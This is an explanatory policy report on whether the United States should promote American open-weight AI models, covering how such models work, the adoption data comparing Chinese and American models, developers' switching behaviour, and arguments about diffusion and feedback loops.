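# Promoting American open-weight AI models: does the strategy hold up under both slow and fast takeoff?

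## What are open-weight models, and why does the United States want to promote its own?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published the numbers that make it work. Many of the best-known AI systems, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, instead stay on machines the developer controls, and customers use them over the internet. In the early years of chatbots, the most prominent published models came from the American company Meta. By 2026, Washington was worried about Chinese ones (Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot AI's Kimi), and American companies had begun to build products on them. The federal government has wanted strong American open models since July 2025, and much of the US technology industry agrees. Whether the policy is wise depends on what publishing a model gives away and how fast AI advances.

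### Weights, and what can be done with them

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A training program has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with what follows, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make later predictions better. After enough rounds, the numbers encode most of what the model can do. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or permission.

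Running a large open-weight model takes a lot of computing power. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). At one byte each, they would take up about 2,800 gigabytes, far more than a laptop's memory can hold. Anyone may download such a model, but most of those who run it will be firms with their own servers or cloud companies that rent it out.

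On 5 August 2025, the French telecommunications company Orange (2025) announced that it would do this itself, running OpenAI's new open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on its own hardware, from large data centres in France to small on-site servers. Orange's machines would process customers' questions without OpenAI seeing the questions or the answers, which matters to a company working under the data laws of 26 countries. Orange also planned to fine-tune the models on samples of African regional languages, adjusting the weights so that the models handle those languages better. As Mukherjee reported for Reuters, fine-tuning does not require the data on which OpenAI trained the original models. Orange's press release describes a plan, so it is good evidence of what the weights permit but no evidence of how well the project went.

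A derivative is a model made by further training or adapting a published one. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the American coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The product's name doesn't show that it is based on a Chinese model.

Distillation means putting many questions to one model and training another on its answers. Orange planned to distil gpt-oss into smaller models for particular jobs. But distillation needs only the answers, not the weights, so a rival can also distil a model it has no copy of by using the ordinary paid service. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of distilling American companies' models this way. Moonshot denied it, and GZERO Media reported that several AI researchers doubted the charge was technically plausible.

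The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access, which it can change. It also keeps an option to withhold, meaning it can refuse, limit or end others' access after learning what the model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most powerful models closed. The frontier is the set of the most capable models that exist at a given time, whether or not they are on sale. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and the first open-weight model reaching it.

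Strictly, an open-source model comes with its training code and data as well as its weights, whereas the developer of an open-weight model may keep the code and data private. Journalists and officials often use the two terms interchangeably. The difference matters to anyone who wants to check why a model behaves as it does, because the weights alone do not show how it was trained or on what data. Open models can also come with conditions on their use. Some recent Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated American use of Chinese models jointly with the House select committee on China.

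### Takeoff speed, and the question it raises

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In a slow takeoff, progress stays near its recent pace for years, so much of AI's effect depends on how it spreads through the economy. In a fast takeoff, AI that does AI research speeds up progress so much that a lead of months becomes a very large gap in capability. Suppose open-weight models trail the frontier by six months. In a slow takeoff, they would be missing about six months of progress at the recent pace. If automated research made progress ten times as fast (an illustrative figure), the same lag would equal five years of progress at that pace.

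Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which are forecasts of when takeoff will start. One forecaster may expect human-level AI researchers in 2028 and a gradual takeoff over the following decade, while another expects them in 2040 and a takeoff within a year. The first forecaster has a shorter timeline but expects a slower takeoff.

People inside the AI laboratories take the possibility of a fast takeoff seriously. In an open letter published on 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, traces their concern to competitive pressure combined with progress accelerated by automated research. The letter is a sign that informed people are worried, but it doesn't measure how likely a fast takeoff is.

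Adoption, meaning how much developers, firms and governments use a model or build on it, brings benefits over years, as people write software around the model and train staff to work with it. But nobody can take back a published model, so whatever it makes possible stays possible, even if progress speeds up and the developer regrets the release.

A policy is robust if it does acceptably well in every scenario taken seriously, not only the most likely one. How much the irreversibility of a release should count also depends on the release's marginal contribution, which is what it makes possible that published models don't already allow. If a Chinese laboratory has published an equally capable model, an American release may add little to the danger.

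### From Llama to Kimi K3

Meta's Llama, first released in February 2023, was the early American default for anyone who wanted a model of their own. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), many Chinese laboratories that later became competitors first built their models on Llama and its architecture. In July 2024, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended that the government monitor open models for risks but not mandate restrictions on them (NTIA, 2024), so the official preference for publishing models predates the current administration.

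In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step before answering. R1 was evidence that a Chinese laboratory could do more than adapt American models. Its quality and low cost shocked investors, and the chip maker Nvidia suffered what Stanford HAI calls the biggest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history.

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The passage on open models, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in full, gives both practical and strategic reasons for supporting them. Startups can use open models without depending on a closed provider. Many businesses and governments hold sensitive data that they cannot send to closed providers, and academic researchers often need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments. Strategically, open models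 could become global standards in some areas of business and in research worldwide, so the plan says America must have "leading open models founded on American values". Under the plan, developers still decide whether to publish their models, and the government creates a supportive environment.

Five recommended actions follow:

- build a financial market for computing power, with spot and forward contracts, so that startups and academics need not sign long leases with the big cloud companies;
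- work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models and data through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), then a pilot programme;
- put NAIRR on a lasting operational footing;
- publish a new national plan for AI research and development;
- bring interested parties together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

None of the five pays a company to train a strong model and give it away. The case for academic research also depends on access to training data, which an open-weight release need not include. Promoting open-weight models is also in tension with the diplomacy chapter of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, because adversaries can download the models too. The plan's summary of that chapter calls for driving the adoption of American AI throughout the world while preventing adversaries from "free-riding on our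 innovation and investment".

OpenAI published gpt-oss two weeks after the plan. Microsoft's *OpenAI’s open‑source model* notes that this was the company's first open-weight release since GPT-2, which came out in 2019. Meta, meanwhile, was concentrating on closed models by December 2025, according to an AFP report in Arab News, and in April 2026 it released Llama's successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model. Meta had made open weights common practice in the United States, but it stopped releasing the weights of its best models just as the government began to ask for more open models.

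Moonshot presented its Kimi K3 model in Shanghai in July 2026, and reports said it rivalled the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. The weights became available for download on 27 July. The White House was reportedly considering adding Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. Before the weights were released, a group of technology companies had signed an open letter defending open models, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. That week's debate mixed two questions, whether Americans should be free to use Chinese models and whether powerful weights should be public at all. A person can consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second.

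Federal action since then has been uneven. On 20 August Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, pointed out that the White House had left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security. In November, after a seven-month investigation, the two House committees reported that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. Their first group of recommendations was about building one.

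The committees want to avoid dependence on Chinese models, which they compare to dependence on Huawei. Small American carriers bought the Chinese firm's network equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is imperfect because a firm can run a downloaded model with no connection to China, and Beijing cannot switch off a copy already on an American server. Airbnb, which uses Qwen in customer service, says it runs Chinese models only through American service providers. Beijing could, however, withhold the next version, and the House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that it has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. That would hurt a company that has built its products around one family of models, though more slowly than compromised equipment would hurt a carrier.

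### What "promoting" can mean

The word covers measures that differ greatly in cost and in what they commit the government to:

- Permission to publish. This is the cheapest measure and largely the existing one. In August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing advanced models before release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's summary of American press reports, it covers closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities, on a voluntary basis, and leaves American open-weight models out, though a jump in capability could bring them in later.
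- Public computing power and data. NAIRR is the existing vehicle. The House committees want a larger "national American open-weight initiative" with public computing power, shared facilities for evaluation and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. The last item would seem to mean distillation by permission.
- Procurement. Agencies could prefer American open-weight models when they buy AI, which would give developers a paying customer. The committees' proposals work mainly by exclusion: they would bar Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts.
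- Subsidy, in the sense of paying for models that their makers then give away. The committees describe Chinese developers as sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing, so an American company that must earn its costs back starts at a disadvantage.
- Export support. The Action Plan, as Axios (2025) quoted it, commits the United States to exporting its "full AI technology stack", from hardware to standards, to countries that join its alliance. Models are part of the stack, but the offer could as well consist of closed models running in American-built data centres.
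- Limits on Chinese rivals. An order made public in October 2026 banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees would also remove Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A milder idea, which Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes, would have companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models.

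Limits of this last kind do not add any American open-weight models. They may lead customers to switch to closed American services, which would reduce reliance on China without promoting open weights.

### Three positions

Some people want to publish models to win adoption. They argue that the world will build on whichever good models are freely available, so those models should be American. Fortune (2026) described the July letter as a call of this kind, led by Nvidia and Microsoft. Others want to keep the strongest models closed, arguing that a developer should not give up control of a system whose dangers it may discover only later. A third group accepts open weights for models that pass a test, either of safety or of how little the release adds to what is already public.

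Some companies fall between these camps. OpenAI signed the letter and published gpt-oss, yet keeps its best models closed. Anthropic publishes no weights for its Claude models, but its chief executive, Amodei, wrote on 27 July that he did not want a ban on open weights and asked for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Companies on both sides also have a commercial interest in the dispute, since open models create demand for Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud, while Anthropic earns its revenue from closed ones. Even the same safety test would affect open and closed models differently. If a closed model does badly, its developer can add safeguards, restrict who uses it and tighten both after launch. The developer of an open-weight model has to decide once whether to release the weights, based on what it knows at the time.

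## How far ahead are Chinese open models in use, and how long do such leads last?

Nobody knows how many people use a given open-weight model, because anyone with a copy can run it without telling its maker. Researchers instead estimate use from downloads on public sites, the derivatives that developers publish, the text that passes through commercial services, and the models that scientists name in their papers. By most of these measures, Chinese models overtook American ones in 2025 or 2026. The size of their lead depends heavily on the measure, and earlier leaders lost some kinds of use within months while keeping others for years.

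### Downloads and derivatives

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main public site for open-weight models. Lambert also runs the ATOM Project, which campaigns for stronger American open models, so he has a stake in the subject, but much of the data is public. They counted any request for a model's files as a download, whether it came from a person or an automated program. China passed the United States in late July 2025, and by March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. A year earlier, the United States had led China by 177 million to 97 million.

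Alibaba's Qwen models account for most of the Chinese total, with 942 million downloads. All other Chinese labs together had roughly 210 million, less than a third of the American figure.

The method may also exaggerate how fast the gap widened. For the period up to July 2025, Lambert and Brand used figures that Hugging Face supplied for six large publishers, and they removed suspicious spikes. From August 2025 they added raw counts from their own daily collection without removing spikes, and the gap grew from 23 million to 428 million. Noise could explain some of that growth, but probably not all of it. A count by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face suggests the lead was narrow at first. Chinese open-weight models had 17.1% of all AI model downloads worldwide in the year to August 2025, and American ones had 15.86%, as Choo reported for the Korean outlet DigitalToday.

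Derivatives are better evidence than downloads that somebody built something, since making one takes more work. Lambert and Brand identified them by a tag in which the uploader names the parent model, and excluded any with five or fewer downloads. China's share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. The February figure may slightly overstate China's position, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Qwen alone accounted for 69% of the month's new derivatives, compared with its usual 40% or somewhat more since May 2025.

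Download counts can understate or overstate use. A company that copies a model once to its own servers and then answers millions of customers adds one download, so Orange's planned use of gpt-oss would barely affect the count. The counts also miss use of the copies that cloud companies keep and downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope. But automated software tests download the same small models repeatedly, which probably inflates the count for Qwen, whose most popular models are small. Lambert and Brand reply that other usage data follow the same trend. This reasonably supports the direction of the trend, but other data give quite different sizes for the lead.

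### Tokens, with and without the closed models

A token is a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. Token counts measure how much a model is used, so unused downloads don't count. The most detailed public figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. It gave Lambert and Brand monthly data on the ten most-used open models. Chinese models' share of the tokens among those ten rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the fourteen months to January 2026. These shares exclude closed models and open models outside the top ten.

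*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) compares the use of Chinese open models with that of closed models as well as other open ones. The researchers, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens processed through OpenRouter. Chinese open models averaged 13.0% of the platform's weekly tokens between November 2024 and November 2025, the year when they took over the open-model ranking. Their share rose from a low of 1.2% to nearly 30% in some weeks. Open models from the rest of the world averaged 13.7%, and closed models about 70%.

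A small sample of requests that OpenRouter sorted by topic suggests that more than half of open-model tokens went to role-play, such as interactive fiction and games, which is not what officials have in mind when they talk of global standards. For Chinese open models, role-play made up about a third of tokens, and programming and technology made up 39%.

By autumn 2026 the Chinese share had grown a great deal. Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights, wrote in OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* that open-weight models carried about 60% of weekly tokens, and that Chinese laboratories had built the models behind two thirds of those. Together, these figures imply that Chinese open-weight models carried about 40% of all tokens on the platform. American-headquartered companies served 44% of the tokens on Chinese-built models, so much of this use involved no Chinese servers. Dong-Ilbo's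 *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reports that Chinese companies received about 48% of requests in the week of 5–11 October, compared with 40.3% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined.

Yet newspapers reported a lead of more than four to one for the same week. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives 86.7 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19.0 trillion for American ones. These add up to only 106 of the 172 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processed, apparently because they cover just the highest-ranked models and leave out American companies' lower-ranked ones. Counting tokens rather than requests also gives more weight to long requests, and Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming requests often exceed 20,000 input tokens.

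Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives similar sums for September. Its *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives them for the top nine models in November.

| Week in 2026 | All tokens on OpenRouter (trillions) | Leading Chinese models | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 |
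| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 |

The ratio between the last two columns means little, but the Chinese column is a useful minimum. Chinese models handled about half or more of the platform's traffic throughout the autumn. Around the start of December, *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*, from the Turkish technology outlet DonanımHaber, put the share at about two thirds. These totals group models by country, so they may include Chinese models whose weights are not public. That could be why they exceed the 40% implied by Walker's figures.

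Open-weight models have a smaller share of spending than of use. They received only 26% of spending on OpenRouter, according to Walker. At Vercel, an American cloud company with a similar service, their share of tokens rose from 13% in April to 56% in August 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Their share of spending in August was 14%, while Anthropic alone received 64%. Customers were sending bulk work to cheap open models and still paying American companies for the rest.

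Both services also attract developers who like to compare models. Yicai Global noted that OpenRouter's data exclude use through the model makers' own services, the big clouds, companies' private servers and consumer apps such as ChatGPT.

### Use outside China

Lambert and Brand sort downloads by where the model's maker is headquartered, not by where the user is. Some of Qwen's billion downloads may come from developers in China, who would be hard to win over with an American release. The best evidence on where users are comes from science.

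Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for the names of AI models. He trained software to recognise when a name such as Gemini or Solar referred to the model, and whether the researchers had used the model or only mentioned it. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Papers that used a single family of models are the most informative, since a paper comparing many models will include any prominent one. Among single-family papers from the first half of 2026, 22.0% used Qwen, 8.6% used Llama and 0.7% used gpt-oss. OpenAI's GPT family still led with 44.2%, down from 80.9% in 2023.

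After adjusting for field and date, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of single-family papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. In the second group, 18.5% used a non-Chinese open model, about twice the share that used a Chinese one.

That finding is somewhat uncertain because Dunivin could establish an author's country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. Papers also appear months after the work they describe, so the figures leave out the surge in Chinese models during 2026 and much of the adoption of gpt-oss.

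Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found less of a divide, with researchers in China and the United States engaging with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. The studies may disagree partly because Jin and colleagues traced references to models, while Dunivin tried to isolate actual use. Among software developers, Jin and colleagues found that uptake was similar in both countries just after a release but plateaued earlier in the United States.

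American patents almost never mention Qwen or DeepSeek, though they often name Llama, ChatGPT and Claude. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies avoid naming Chinese models in legal documents, and that patents therefore understate the models' commercial role. At least one commercial use of a Chinese model, Cursor's Composer 2, is easy to miss.

### Small downloads, large traffic

Models with fewer than 10 billion weights make up about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. A model of that size can run on a good laptop or a single graphics card. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models drew 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Qwen has a clear lead in every size range except above 250 billion weights, where DeepSeek has 47% of downloads.

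Token traffic goes mainly to much larger models. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash, with 309 billion weights, in December 2025, and by January it had 27.2% of the tokens among OpenRouter's top ten open models, without a comparable number of downloads. A few hosting companies can each download such a model once and serve everyone. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models under 15 billion weights were losing share on OpenRouter, but warned that people often run small models on their own machines, where no service can count the tokens. Downloads therefore mostly reflect people running small models themselves, rather than the rented use of large models that makes up most token traffic.

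Because small models collect so many more downloads, raw totals make a poor test of whether a large model has succeeded. Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) to correct for this:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is the number of downloads model m has collected t days after its release. C₁₀ is the number the tenth-ranked model in the same size class, b, had collected at the same age. A score above 1 means model m is ahead of the tenth-ranked model. The score uses the tenth-ranked model instead of the average because one extremely popular model can greatly raise an average.

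OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 21.5 million downloads after 180 days. Its score was 20.3, the ratio of those downloads to the cutoff of a little over one million for models with 100 to 250 billion weights. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, another American model in that class, scored 11.0 after 60 days. Some well-known Chinese models scored much lower. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.59 after 90 days, and MiniMax M2.1 fell from 4.2 in its first week to 0.8 after three months. Others did well, including Kimi K2.5, which scored 9.6 after 90 days.

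The scores are good evidence that a strong American model can still find users. They are weaker evidence about its share of the whole market, because some size classes have much more competition than others. After 60 days, gpt-oss-120b had 6.5 million downloads and a score of 13.7. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had almost as many downloads, 6.3 million, but scored only 4.1 because there are many popular models with 1 to 5 billion weights. RAM also shares the faults of the download counts it is based on. DeepSeek V3.2 had about 650,000 downloads at 90 days and 16 million by late May 2026, so low early downloads need not mean low downloads later.

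### What happened to Mistral and Llama

Mistral was the first leader among open models after ChatGPT appeared. In December 2023, developers based 57% of new derivatives on its models, but by February 2026 all European models together accounted for 4%. Llama took the lead after Mistral, and its decline looks quite different depending on the measure. The figures for papers below are Dunivin's, and the rest come from Lambert and Brand.

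| Measure of Llama's use | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens among OpenRouter's top ten open models | 37.4% (January 2025) | 0% (August 2025) |
| New derivatives | 44% (August 2024) | 11% (February 2026) |
| Papers using several model families | 58.7% (2024) | 41.3% (first half of 2026) |
| Cumulative downloads | 324 million (September 2025) | 476 million (March 2026) |

The zero means that no Llama model made the monthly top ten, though some people may still have been using Llama. It went from more than a third of the traffic to none of the visible traffic in seven months. Its share of derivatives fell more slowly, by three quarters over a year and a half.

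The decline barely showed in downloads. People and programs downloaded Llama models another 152 million times in the six months to March 2026, more than the all-time total for Mistral's models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in July 2024, was still the most downloaded model of its size in May 2026, with 152.4 million downloads to 133.8 million for its closest Qwen rival. Some of that is probably inertia, because code in tutorials and automated tests keeps downloading the model it names until someone edits it, even when better models exist.

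Llama's fall is also a special case, since the Llama 4 models of April 2025 disappointed developers and Meta then turned towards closed models. A company that kept publishing strong models might have kept its lead longer. DeepSeek kept publishing, yet its two main models' share of tokens among the top ten open models fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026. By that autumn, a new DeepSeek model was back in first place.

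### How quickly developers switch

On a service like OpenRouter, switching models can be as simple as changing a name in a line of code. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month they first tried a model and measured how many came back in later months. Tunguz (2025), an investor, calculated from their charts that most models lose 60–70% of users within the first month.

In a few groups, many users stayed. Of those who started with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, about 40% were still active five months later. Aubakirova and colleagues think that these users had a valuable job no earlier model could do, built their systems around the first model that could, and had little reason to switch. This is plausible, but the researchers could not check what the jobs were because they had no access to the text of the requests.

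The paper's clear examples of lasting user loyalty are all closed models. Users of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick left at about the same rate regardless of when they started using it. DeepSeek also had no stable core of early users, although some who left came back a month or more later, perhaps after trying alternatives.

Users can leave a model without leaving the company that made it. DeepSeek released an updated V4.1 Flash on 17 October 2026, and the new version led OpenRouter in the week to 25 October with 33.6 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). By late November it was handling 65 trillion tokens a week, while the older version had fallen from 41 trillion in early October to 15 trillion. If retention were measured by model, many of those users would count as lost, though DeepSeek had kept them. Similarly, nine in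 ten Vercel teams using Anthropic's expensive Claude Fable 5 cut back on it in August, and more of them moved to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 than to any other model.

Customers also switch between makers and between countries. Chinese models dominated open-model programming work on OpenRouter in mid-2025. Models from elsewhere had taken more than half of that work by the last quarter, but their share then slipped. Tunguz described the overall lead among open models passing from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi around the turn of 2026. Later launches from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent changed the ranking again.

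Almost all of the companies in that succession are Chinese, so the national lead has outlasted each company's. By 22 November 2026, Chinese models had been ahead of American ones in OpenRouter's weekly ranking for 30 weeks. In the same week of 2025, MiniMax M2 was the only Chinese model in the top nine. The most likely explanation is that Chinese companies keep releasing good models. On Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024. China took the lead in cumulative downloads about seven months later.

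### What this implies about lock-in

Lock-in means that users stay with a product because switching is difficult or expensive, even when a better one exists. The evidence suggests very little lock-in for rented open models. A developer on OpenRouter can try a rival model the same day, so the House committees' comparison with Huawei doesn't apply well to this part of the market. Lock-in is more likely where a company has fine-tuned a model, tested it and installed it on its own servers. The slower fall in Llama's derivatives is consistent with that, but counts of new derivatives don't show how long existing products stay in use. Nobody has published a good count of the private installations where switching would be hardest.

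Developers can switch between open models easily, which makes the Chinese lead less alarming but also means an American lead would be less valuable. The gpt-oss models gained many users within months, and around the start of December Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which the company offered for free, was in OpenRouter's top ten. An American laboratory with a better open model could probably win back many developers within a year, but it would have to keep releasing better models to retain them. Each release would be permanent, while the lead it produced might last anywhere from a few months to a couple of years.

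## What would the United States gain if more developers built on its open models?

Developers who moved to a strong American open model would benefit at once, but the gains to the United States would be less direct, and several would take years. The best-known argument for pursuing those gains is the industry's open letter, which Microsoft published on 24 July 2026. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, according to Willison, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, which left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had not, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

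The signatories' main claim is that America will win through diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use in factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, rather than by owning the single best model. A company with open models to choose from can use a small, cheap one for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when a problem needs one. Open weights also extend competition beyond the model makers, because any cloud company may host the model and compete on price. A customer that holds the weights can keep its data in-house, adapt the model and avoid being tied to one supplier.

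The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The developer loses control of the weights, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that openness also helps defenders, which Amodei disputes. But in Anthropic's response, he agreed with them that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses.

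Events in June 2026 supported the claim about control. *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (Ars Technica, 2026) reported that Washington had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable. The models came back after a two-week standoff between the company and the government, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). A foreign company that had built a product on either model could do nothing about the interruption, but its product would have kept working if it had been running on downloaded weights.

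The letter never mentions China, however, and most of the benefits it describes don't depend on where a model comes from. An American hospital running Qwen on its own servers also gets low prices, control of its data and a choice of suppliers. The letter is therefore a good argument for having strong open models available, but the case for making them in America needs a further reason, either that Chinese models carry dangers of their own or that the supplying country gains something.

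### Does the spread of a technology matter more than its invention?

Research by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, supports the emphasis on diffusion. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he examines how industrial revolutions have changed which country is economically strongest. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, can improve almost every industry. He argues that a country pulls ahead by using these technologies across its whole economy, whereas a common view is that the leader is whichever country invents and dominates the new industries.

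Ding's evidence is three historical cases. In the first industrial revolution, Britain's rivals also had inventors and scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery for many trades. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the new chemical industry, yet the United States became the leading economy as machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through American manufacturing. A century later, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, which Ding attributes to computers spreading more widely through the American economy. In each case he gives much of the credit to training, since the successful country produced large numbers of ordinary engineers.

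Three cases are not many, and national growth has many causes. The process was also slow. American cities had power stations in the 1880s, but the large gains in factory productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants around electric motors.

A more important limit for this policy is that Ding writes about domestic adoption. His argument gives the United States a reason to want American firms to use good models, whoever made them. It gives much less reason to care which models foreign developers use, and wider use abroad also makes other economies more productive.

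The United States may already be ahead in diffusion at home. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) cites a Microsoft estimate that 28.3% of Americans used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 16.3% in China, though the data on China were less complete. It also cites a RAND study that found American chatbots received 93% of worldwide visits to leading chatbot sites in August 2025. The most popular of these products are closed. If Ding is right, the United States already gets much of the benefit of diffusion from closed models, and open ones matter most where closed ones are too expensive or where customers can't send their data to an outside company.

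### The two loops

Luong wrote *Two Loops* for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The paper explains how two feedback loops could give China growing gains from open models.

In the first loop, which is digital, a laboratory publishes a model, developers adapt it, the adaptations attract more users, and other laboratories use what they learn in their next releases. Luong's examples are mostly Chinese companies using each other's work. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model to imitate R1's reasoning, and claims that the result can outperform OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fine-tuned another Qwen model to caption videos, and its version became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. Popular open models can also help a young company raise money. MiniMax listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026,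 and its share price doubled on the first day.

These examples show that a good base model helps the people who build on it, but they are weaker evidence that derivatives improve the base. With open-source software, a programmer can send in a correction for the maintainers to add to the code that everyone uses. Techniques for merging models exist, but none is as routine as accepting a correction to code. If ByteDance publishes its methods, Alibaba can use the ideas when training the next Qwen. That could take only months, but Luong doesn't measure how much of Qwen's improvement came about this way.

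Academic research could help a model's maker in the same way. When scientists test a new training method on Qwen, Alibaba can apply the findings with little extra work, but anyone can read them. DeepSeek popularised large open models with a mixture-of-experts design, which saves computing power by using only part of the network for each piece of text. Luong notes that frontier models now commonly use this design, so American laboratories benefit too.

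Chinese laboratories also benefit from open American models. According to Stanford HAI, DeepSeek built some of its smaller R1 models on Llama 3. Luong reports that Meta turned towards closed models partly because Chinese laboratories were using Llama to speed up their work. American companies can now learn from what Chinese laboratories publish while keeping their own best work private. Publishing more would probably speed up American research, but it would give up some of that advantage.

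The second loop occurs in factories. A manufacturer downloads a small model, fine-tunes it on images from its production line and uses it to find defects. It then trains the model on new cases its cameras record, so the model can handle harder inspections. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where AI working with 5G cameras cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. Small models don't need the most advanced chips, so American export controls barely affect this loop.

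This loop doesn't require a Chinese model either. If a factory in Ohio fine-tuned Qwen, it would collect equally useful data and own them. The data wouldn't automatically reach the model's maker. China has had to build separate channels for that, by creating a national data administration and letting companies record data as assets on their balance sheets. Even so, in April 2025 Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, described the country's good data as "fragmented and scattered".

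The digital loop would be easier for the United States to copy than the physical one. American developers had already published more open models than Chinese developers by the end of 2025 (622 to 337, by Epoch AI's count), so a larger number wouldn't be enough. They would need to release models good enough for people to build on and replace them often, and Chinese laboratories would share in the results. The physical loop depends on factories, sensors and agreements to share data, which a model release can't supply. Luong found no American programme for manufacturing on the scale of China's. The paper suggests that Congress consider extending the Genesis Mission, in which 17 national laboratories work with industry and universities to apply AI to science. This would take years, and it could use models from any country.

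### Chips, clouds and revenue

Income is the gain that can arrive soonest. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), Alibaba gives Qwen away to attract customers to its cloud business, whose AI revenue helps justify about $17 billion a year in new infrastructure. Moonshot's revenue from its paid service reportedly tripled after the company released Kimi K3. Much of that revenue may have come from people who wanted to use a good model without running it themselves. However, Stanford HAI judged in December 2025 that nobody yet knew how lucrative these strategies would be.

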